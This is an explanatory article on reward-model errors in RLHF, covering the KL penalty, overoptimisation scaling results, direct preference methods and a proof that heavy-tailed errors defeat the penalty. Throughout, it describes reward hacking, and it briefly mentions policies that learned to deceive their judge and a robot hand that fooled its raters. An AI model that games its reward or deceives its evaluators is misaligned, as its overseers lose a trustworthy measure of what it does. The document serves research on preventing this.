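# Remedies for faulty reward models: constrained objectives, demonstrations and better preference data

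## How a reward model is learned and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good prose, because picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. Its weak point is that the scores are estimates based on a limited number of human judgements, and training pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring answers, including those whose scores are wrong.

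Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. For any prompt, it gives a probability distribution over possible answers. Training maximises a quantity called the proxy reward. The true reward represents what people want, and nobody can observe it directly. Misspecification is any difference between the two rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "misspecification" more narrowly, for a proxy that ranks some answers in a different order from the true reward.

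### The training pipeline

The usual recipe has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents all of them for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement, first by writing demonstrations, which are examples of the answers the model should give. This produced a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrations by raising their probability. The next stages start from the SFT model, and researchers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy, to measure how far later training moves the model.

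For the next stage, the contractors judged answers instead of writing them. They ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the better one labelled. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they fed in all the pairs from each prompt together.

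The reward model was a copy of an SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into a prediction about the label:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split among labellers. A lead of 1 point predicts that 73 per cent will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 5 points predicts over 99 per cent. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all preference pairs, of

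loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt.

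In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the labels from contractors who had contributed to the training data, and 69.6 per cent of the labels from contractors who had not. The contractors agreed with one another at about the same rate (72.6 per cent). *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes another design, the generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text.

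In the last stage the policy answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody labels anything here. The objective usually has two terms:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

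KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for an answer, averaged over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the policy favours answers that the reference policy almost never produces. The KL penalty subtracted from the reward is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers for which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

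Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that the same paper introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), with everything rescaled to sum to one. Solving for r expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and putting that into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

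loss = −log σ(β · log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

The labels are the same, so a reward that DPO learns implicitly can go wrong in the same ways as an explicit one.

### A prompt with three answers

A nearly perfect reward model can still ruin a policy. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a weak one, a good one, and an exploit, which is a bad answer that the reward model scores very highly.

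| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | −1 | 5 |

The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.399 − 0.001 = 0.398. The reward model looks excellent by the usual test. The proxy correctly orders 99.6 per cent of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, because so few pairs include the exploit. But a policy that maximises the proxy without limit gives the exploit every time, for a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −1. This policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, compared with about 0.9 for a policy that always gives the good answer.

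Moving probability from the weak answer to the good one raises both the proxy reward and the true reward, but moving it to the exploit raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Overoptimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes both from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident but unhelpful answers and the repetition of rare tokens that the reward model happens to favour.

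### Where wrong scores come from

The example assumes a proxy reward of 5. In practice, wrong scores have at least three sources, which call for different remedies.

Some labels are mistakes. Labellers skim, tire and misread, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that payment per example gives them a reason to cut corners. Random mistakes do limited damage. If one label in ten flips by chance, the good answer beats the weak one in about 68 per cent of labels instead of 73 per cent, and the fitted gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. The good answer still scores higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment consistent with this, in which reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got worse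 gradually as random noise replaced real labels. On the safety part of the RewardBench test, they scored 0.897 with clean labels and at least 0.743 in every condition short of fully random labels.

Bias that labellers share does not wash out. If all of them overvalue some feature of the weak answer by 1.5 points, the fitted gap between good and weak becomes −0.5, and a million further labels only confirm the wrong order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the general logic. Deviations that are independent and centred on a stable judgement act as noise, which averaging weakens, but a persistent shift in one direction survives the averaging even when every labeller works alone. Their own candidate for such a shift, stress from the working conditions of annotators, is a hypothesis for which they offer no new data. The logic does not depend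 on it. Casper and colleagues retell a cleaner case, in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between viewer and object, because from there nobody could tell the difference. Checking whether labellers agree would not have caught this, since they all saw the same misleading picture. (Which biases turn up in the labels for language models is a matter for later.)

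The remaining source of error can arise even when the labels are correct. A reward model scores every answer, including answers unlike any in its training data, for which the score is a guess. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may infer that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Strong training makes such errors matter because it moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent among those people labelled. In the three-answer case, a thousand random pairs from the reference policy would contain the exploit about twice.

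Gao and colleagues also argue that this can be told apart from noise. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting answers for a high proxy still raises the true reward, by the fraction Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's gain. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. Such noise therefore makes the proxy overstate the improvement, but it cannot make the true reward fall. In their experiments quality did eventually fall, which they attribute mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, though they allow that noise with a different distribution could also cause a fall.

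How much an error matters also depends on whether the policy can learn to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on programs that mark answers automatically, cites a case from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, in which faulty tests passed some wrong code. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change. The share of wrongly passed answers did not grow over 800 training steps, because the policy had not learned how to produce more of them. A learned reward model gives continuous scores and may well be easier to exploit than these rule-based checkers, but a systematic error that the policy cannot exploit still behaves much like noise.

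The remedies act at different places in this chain. Constraints such as the KL penalty act on the objective. They leave the scores as they are and limit how far or how hard training can push the policy towards high scores, which in the example keeps the exploit near its original probability of 0.001. That helps with unfamiliar answers but does little about a bias that also affects ordinary ones. Methods that use demonstrations act on the target. They train the policy to match what a person wrote, or the score it earned, so when the good answer scores 1, training doesn't push the policy towards an answer that scores 5. Repairs to the preference data act on the score itself, by removing bad labels or collecting new ones where the reward model's scores have been guesses.

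### Testing against a gold reward model

Testing whether any of this works means measuring the true reward as the proxy reward rises, which takes human judgements at every stage of every training run. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a model in place of the humans. Their gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90 per cent of those labels and served as proxies, and the gold model then scored the trained policies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, so the model standing in for them should be too complex for the proxy to learn fully.

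The method makes overoptimisation easy to measure by removing much of the error found in human labelling. The gold model of Gao and colleagues always marked its higher-scoring answer as the better one, so there were no random mistakes. Shared bias could not appear either, because the gold model's quirks counted as the truth. Most of the proxy's remaining error comes from sparse data and unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues say their main omission is the gap between labels and real human intent, and that reward models may resemble one another too much for the results to apply to people.

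A recent experiment illustrates how large the omission can be. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the one with more votes as preferred. The model agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. But people wrote those stories, and the gold model was meant to rate stories written by policies in training. When one policy reached its highest gold rating, 94 per cent of its stories began with the same line, which is hard to reconcile with good creative writing.

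The same experiment suggests that a more accurate judge is not always a better reward model. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the gold labels more often than judges that answered at once, but the quick judges trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy still matters. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which judges at or below 81 per cent accuracy left a policy worse than it began, while those at or above 92 per cent improved it. The quick judges' advantage is also uncertain, because the gold model was itself a quick judge from the same Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare the resulting stories, it chose those from the quick judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

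## The KL penalty and what controlled tests found

The KL penalty is the standard guard against overoptimisation. Lambert calls it the main lever in practice in the lecture slides *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so one can derive what the penalty should do and compare that with experimental results.

### The penalised objective and its solution

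Written out for a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The best possible policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Put this into J, and the reference probabilities cancel:

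J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is largest when π equals π\*. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward answers.

The ratio between any two answers makes the tilt easier to read:

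π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that worked with one reward model may be much too high or too low for another. When two answers have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, even if one answer is right and the other wrong.

### The penalty during training

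A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-ratio for the whole answer is therefore a sum over tokens, which lets the training code charge for each token separately:

charge at token t = β · [log π(token t | text so far) − log π₀(token t | text so far)]

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. With β = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference policy incurs a penalty of 0.1 · log 5, or about 0.16. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference policy does, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the total reward. Averaged over many of the policy's answers, the total penalty per answer is β times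 the KL divergence. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes a series of small updates from batches of scored answers, only approach π\*.

The simplest choice is to fix β for the whole run. Developers can instead set a target divergence, and the training code raises β slightly when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below. A target is easier to reuse with another reward model because it does not depend on the scale of the scores, but developers still have to choose it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a schedule that divides the initial β by two in the second round of training, by three in the third, and so on. This did notably better than a fixed β, but not as well as moving the reference policy.

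### The three-answer prompt under the penalty

In the example from the previous section, the exploit has a reference probability of 0.001, a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 5. The formula gives the following policies:

| β | P(weak) | P(good) | P(exploit) | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.404 | 0.398 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 0.566 | 0.508 | 0.04 |
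| 1.3 | 0.398 | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.726 | 0.540 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.592 | 0.081 | 0.997 | 0.511 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.861 | 4.422 | −0.746 | 5.60 |

At β = 2 the exploit's multiplier is e^2.5, or about 12, which raises its probability from one in a thousand to only about one in a hundred. Most of the probability that moves goes from the weak answer to the good one, so the true reward rises. At β = 1 the exploit's multiplier is 148. Halving β again, to 0.5, squares that to about 22,000, while the good answer's multiplier rises only from 2.7 to 7.4, so the exploit becomes the most likely answer.

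The exploit becomes more likely than the good answer when β falls to about 0.67. If it had been ten times rarer in the reference policy, this would have happened at about 0.48, so making an exploit much rarer lowers the threshold only modestly.

The true reward peaks at a β of roughly 1.3, and by the time β has fallen to 0.83, the policy is worse than it was before training. The proxy reward and the KL divergence, which a developer can observe, both keep rising past the peak, so they don't reveal it.

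### The measurements of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to trace how quality changes as optimisation proceeds, with GPT-3 policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but a larger n still means stronger optimisation, and its KL divergence follows from n alone:

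KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward, measured from the starting policy's level, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here, a controls the early rise and b the later fall. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

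Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000, so it does more than fit the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which means it cannot be right for very small distances.

As reward models grew larger, *b* shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while in reinforcement learning *a* hardly changed. A larger reward model therefore left the early gains much the same but delayed the decline. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no more gold reward than one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave substantially more.

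Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once policies were capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

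Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, about ten times as much according to Lambert's summary. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL.

Gao and colleagues ran all these reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty because of the results of a separate test, in which they varied the penalty coefficient using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies earned a higher proxy reward. Theory predicts this, because no policy at the same distance from the reference can have a higher average proxy reward than π\*. But their gold reward was no higher. It depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just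 made the policy stop moving sooner, which they describe as similar to early stopping.

If they are right, a developer could do equally well by training without a penalty and stopping at the same KL divergence. They add that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also restrains the policy by limiting how far each update moves it from a recent version of itself. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. Lambert's textbook chapter on overoptimisation says instead that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though it requires more training steps. The chapter offers no measurements to support this, so Gao's experiment is the better evidence, even though it covers only one setup.

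### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia open language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

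They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three losses depend on the margin m in the DPO loss, which is β times the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises −log σ(m), IPO minimises (m − 1)², and SLiC minimises max(0, 1 − m). To reach m = 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the policy drift further.

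All three methods' win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most runs with a small β peaked after a quarter of the data and deteriorated over the rest. Repeated training on the same examples cannot explain the decline, because it began before the model had seen any pair twice. The smallest models overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was the most stable method and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

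The IPO paper had argued that DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the margin gets, whereas IPO's is lowest at a margin of exactly 1. This is probably only part of the explanation, because SLiC's loss also stops falling once the margin reaches 1, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. Unlike both, IPO penalizes margins above 1.

Gao's reinforcement learning curve, with win rates in place of gold reward, fitted these runs with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Gao's best-of-n curve, which is quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than any particular formula for it.

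Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no preference pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy makes A and B equally likely. One label prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever A and B have equal probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50 per cent has the same loss as one that gives each of them 5 per cent and puts 90 per cent on C, which appears in neither label. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so they leave most of the policy undetermined. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. Reinforcement learning at least applies its KL penalty to whatever the policy writes, including answers that nobody has labelled.

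### Later experiments

The closest recent replication is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters. Their proxies have between 0.6 billion and 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed policy, then either selected among them by best-of-n or reweighted them by the exponential formula. Reweighting tests the exact solution of the penalised objective instead of an algorithm's approximation to it.

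The highest gold reward reached grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95 per cent or slightly more when noise had flipped a third of them. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues also offer a reason why the square root of the KL divergence appears so often. If the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses among them without regard to reward, then a policy at KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). The gain from M comparisons has a similar limit, which grows with the logarithm of M and holds however far the policy moves. The KL budget should therefore also grow with the logarithm of M, and a larger budget only adds room for overoptimisation.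 These results assume the thin tails of a normal distribution. If the reward model's errors have heavier tails, the KL penalty can fail completely, as a proof in the next section shows.

Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the proxy was a smaller judge that scored answers without reasoning first, they saw Gao's pattern again, with the proxy's scores still rising as the gold judge's began to fall. A KL penalty did not help, so they left it out of their main runs. Proxies that did reason produced policies with very high gold scores, but those policies had learned to deceive the gold judge, so they are a doubtful exception to Gao's pattern.

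The pattern also holds for newer direct methods. *RePO* (2025) introduces one that needs no reference policy, and Gao's curve fits its win rates when the average margin replaces the KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues used a version of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new answers for a fixed judge to compare. In one run, the gold model's rating of the policy rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, even though the policy kept writing new answers. A policy trained with a judge that had received no special training peaked lower but finished higher, at 542.

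The rise and fall has held up across several model families and training methods, though the judge of quality was nearly always another model. There is less evidence for the claim that the penalty amounts to early stopping. Liu and colleagues' experience is consistent with it, as is a result in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, stopping the run when a detector signalled reward hacking gave higher win rates than training with a KL penalty. Unlike a penalty, which fixes the stopping point in advance, a detector can respond to what the policy is doing.

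### Choosing β

The theory does not give the right value of β, which depends on how rare the exploits are and how highly the reward model scores them. Anyone who knew that could correct the scores instead. Developers therefore have to train with several values and compare the policies using human judgement or a stronger judge, and each value requires a separate training run.

The same β also has to be used for every prompt. Suppose a second prompt has a weak answer with a reference probability of 0.6, a good one with 0.4, and no exploit. At β = 0.5, the policy would give the good answer 83 per cent of the time, without causing harm. At β = 1.3, the best setting for the first prompt, it would give the good answer only 59 per cent of the time. The penalty depends only on the change in probability, so it restricts useful and harmful changes of the same size equally.

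*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measures such a loss in experiments where an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty made wrong answers rarer among those accepted, and accuracy reached 0.978. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this benefit, and accuracy was only 0.821. This happened because all accepted answers earn the same reward, so by the ratio formula a penalised policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy. This helps only where training without the penalty would have made the wrong answers more common.

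*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that succeeded without any KL penalty. It also raises a more basic objection, that a policy confined to a smaller region still maximises a wrong score there. In the three-answer prompt, the exploit has the highest score, so every value of β leaves it more likely than the 0.001 it started with. Similarly, if labellers share a bias that puts the good answer half a point below the weak one, every value of β makes the good answer rarer relative to the weak one, though a larger β makes the drop smaller.

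## A proof that the KL penalty can fail

The KL penalty protects against a faulty reward model only if a large gain in proxy reward requires a large KL divergence. The previous section showed that this holds for normally distributed rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that for some other distributions, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

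### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as a sum, U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Each of the three has a distribution over the reference policy's answers, and what matters is how quickly its upper tail thins out. Let T(x) be the probability of a value above x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · T(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

This means that T(x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In a light-tailed distribution, it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while power laws, such as T(x) proportional to 1/x², are heavy-tailed. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution span a range of less than 10, while 10,000 from a heavy-tailed distribution include values around 400.

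### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

Suppose the reference policy's average reward is about zero, but for ever larger values of R there is an answer with reward R and reference probability 1/R². Now raise the probability of one such answer to 10/R and scale the others down to make room. The average reward rises by about (10/R) · R = 10, whatever R is. The KL divergence is about (10/R) · (log(10R) − 1), which shrinks as R grows:

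| Reward R | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00015 |

Even with β = 1,000, the penalty in the last row would be only 0.15. The gain of 10 is arbitrary too, since a probability of 1,000/R would give a gain of 1,000 and the divergence would still fall towards zero as R grew.

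The general proof scales up the probabilities of all answers with a reward above a threshold t until they total c/t. Since each of these answers is worth more than t, the average reward rises by at least about c. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/T(t)), where T(t) is the original probability of a reward above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. In a normal distribution, it grows like t²/2, so the divergence increases with the threshold.

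Kwa and colleagues then extend the result to language models. The score depends only on the finished answer, so they can first choose new probabilities for whole answers and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce them. The exact solution from the previous section does not apply here, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum.

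A companion theorem shows that if the true reward V is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy must have almost the same average true reward. Together, the two theorems show that a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no improvement in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little dramatic, since they prove that optimisation can achieve nothing, not that it does great harm. If V is also heavy-tailed, the guarantee no longer holds. The true reward could then even fall without limit, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same result.

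### When weakening the penalty helps

With light-tailed error the outcome can be the opposite. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The exact solution shows why. It multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't favour one value of V over another, so the policy pursues the true reward as though the error were absent. It does spend some of its KL divergence on error, so only part of the gain in proxy reward is real, as in the earlier case of normally distributed noise. (Strictly, the tails have to be thinner than every exponential curve, or Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

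The same contrast appears without the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a policy that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. They also simulated best-of-n sampling with independent V and X. With normal error, the true reward kept rising with n. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it rose at first and then began to fall, usually at an n between 100 and 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved separately, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether optimising the measure becomes useless or harmful.

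### Does the error depend on the true reward?

Only the reassuring theorem assumes that a reward model's error is independent of the answer's quality, and real reward models probably violate that assumption. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as optimisation went on, which shouldn't happen if the error is independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

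Assuming only that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward does not guarantee that the true reward keeps growing. Both conditions hold in an example from Kwa and colleagues, where the true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Nearly all of the very highest proxy rewards then come from the middle band, where V cannot exceed 1, so the true reward stops growing. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because an answer near the top of the band needs less error to reach the same proxy reward.

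The effect of selecting on the proxy depends on how the error and the true reward are related, not just on whether they are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies selection by a rising threshold without assuming that the two are independent. When they are jointly normal and the true reward varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy still raises the true reward without limit. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with small true rewards, and selection drives the true reward down to its minimum, oddly doing so faster when the error's tail is thinner.

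### Would training find such policies?

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case the true reward could grow too. Training would also struggle to find the answer in the last row of the table, which the reference policy would give once in a trillion attempts. The reinforcement learning stage for InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. Training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never samples, so it would first have to reinforce less extreme answers that lead to this one.

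Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this failure with the small open model Pythia 1B. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the penalty to target a fixed KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its answers were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

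They consider a fixed KL target especially risky. With the divergence fixed, a policy can raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by either exploiting less often or letting its ordinary answers get worse. They expect the ordinary answers to get worse, since by then their quality contributes very little to the total reward. The finished policy may be hard to tell from the reference policy because its exploits are so rare. During training, however, those exploits would stand out in a log of rewards, since each needs an enormous score to have any effect.

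### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 answers of up to 133 tokens sampled from the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama answers. Starling's scores for random tokens included one outlier and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. They could fit either a light-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution.

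Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran an adversarial search, which changed tokens over 1,000 rounds to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with a printed average of 0.3329 for Llama's own answers, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Consider a policy that produces this sequence 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama:

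KL divergence ≈ 0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35

gain in reward = 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019

The printed gain, 0.0257, is the sum of the two scores rather than their difference. Llama's average may have been −0.3329, with the minus sign lost in printing. The gain is tiny either way. A policy with the same divergence could produce only the best-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's answers.

These tests measured the proxy reward, not the error. A light-tailed sum of V and X suggests that the error is light-tailed too, unless heavy tails in the two happen to cancel. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Strictly speaking, no such reward model can be heavy-tailed, because a finite set of sequences has a highest score. In practice, it matters whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

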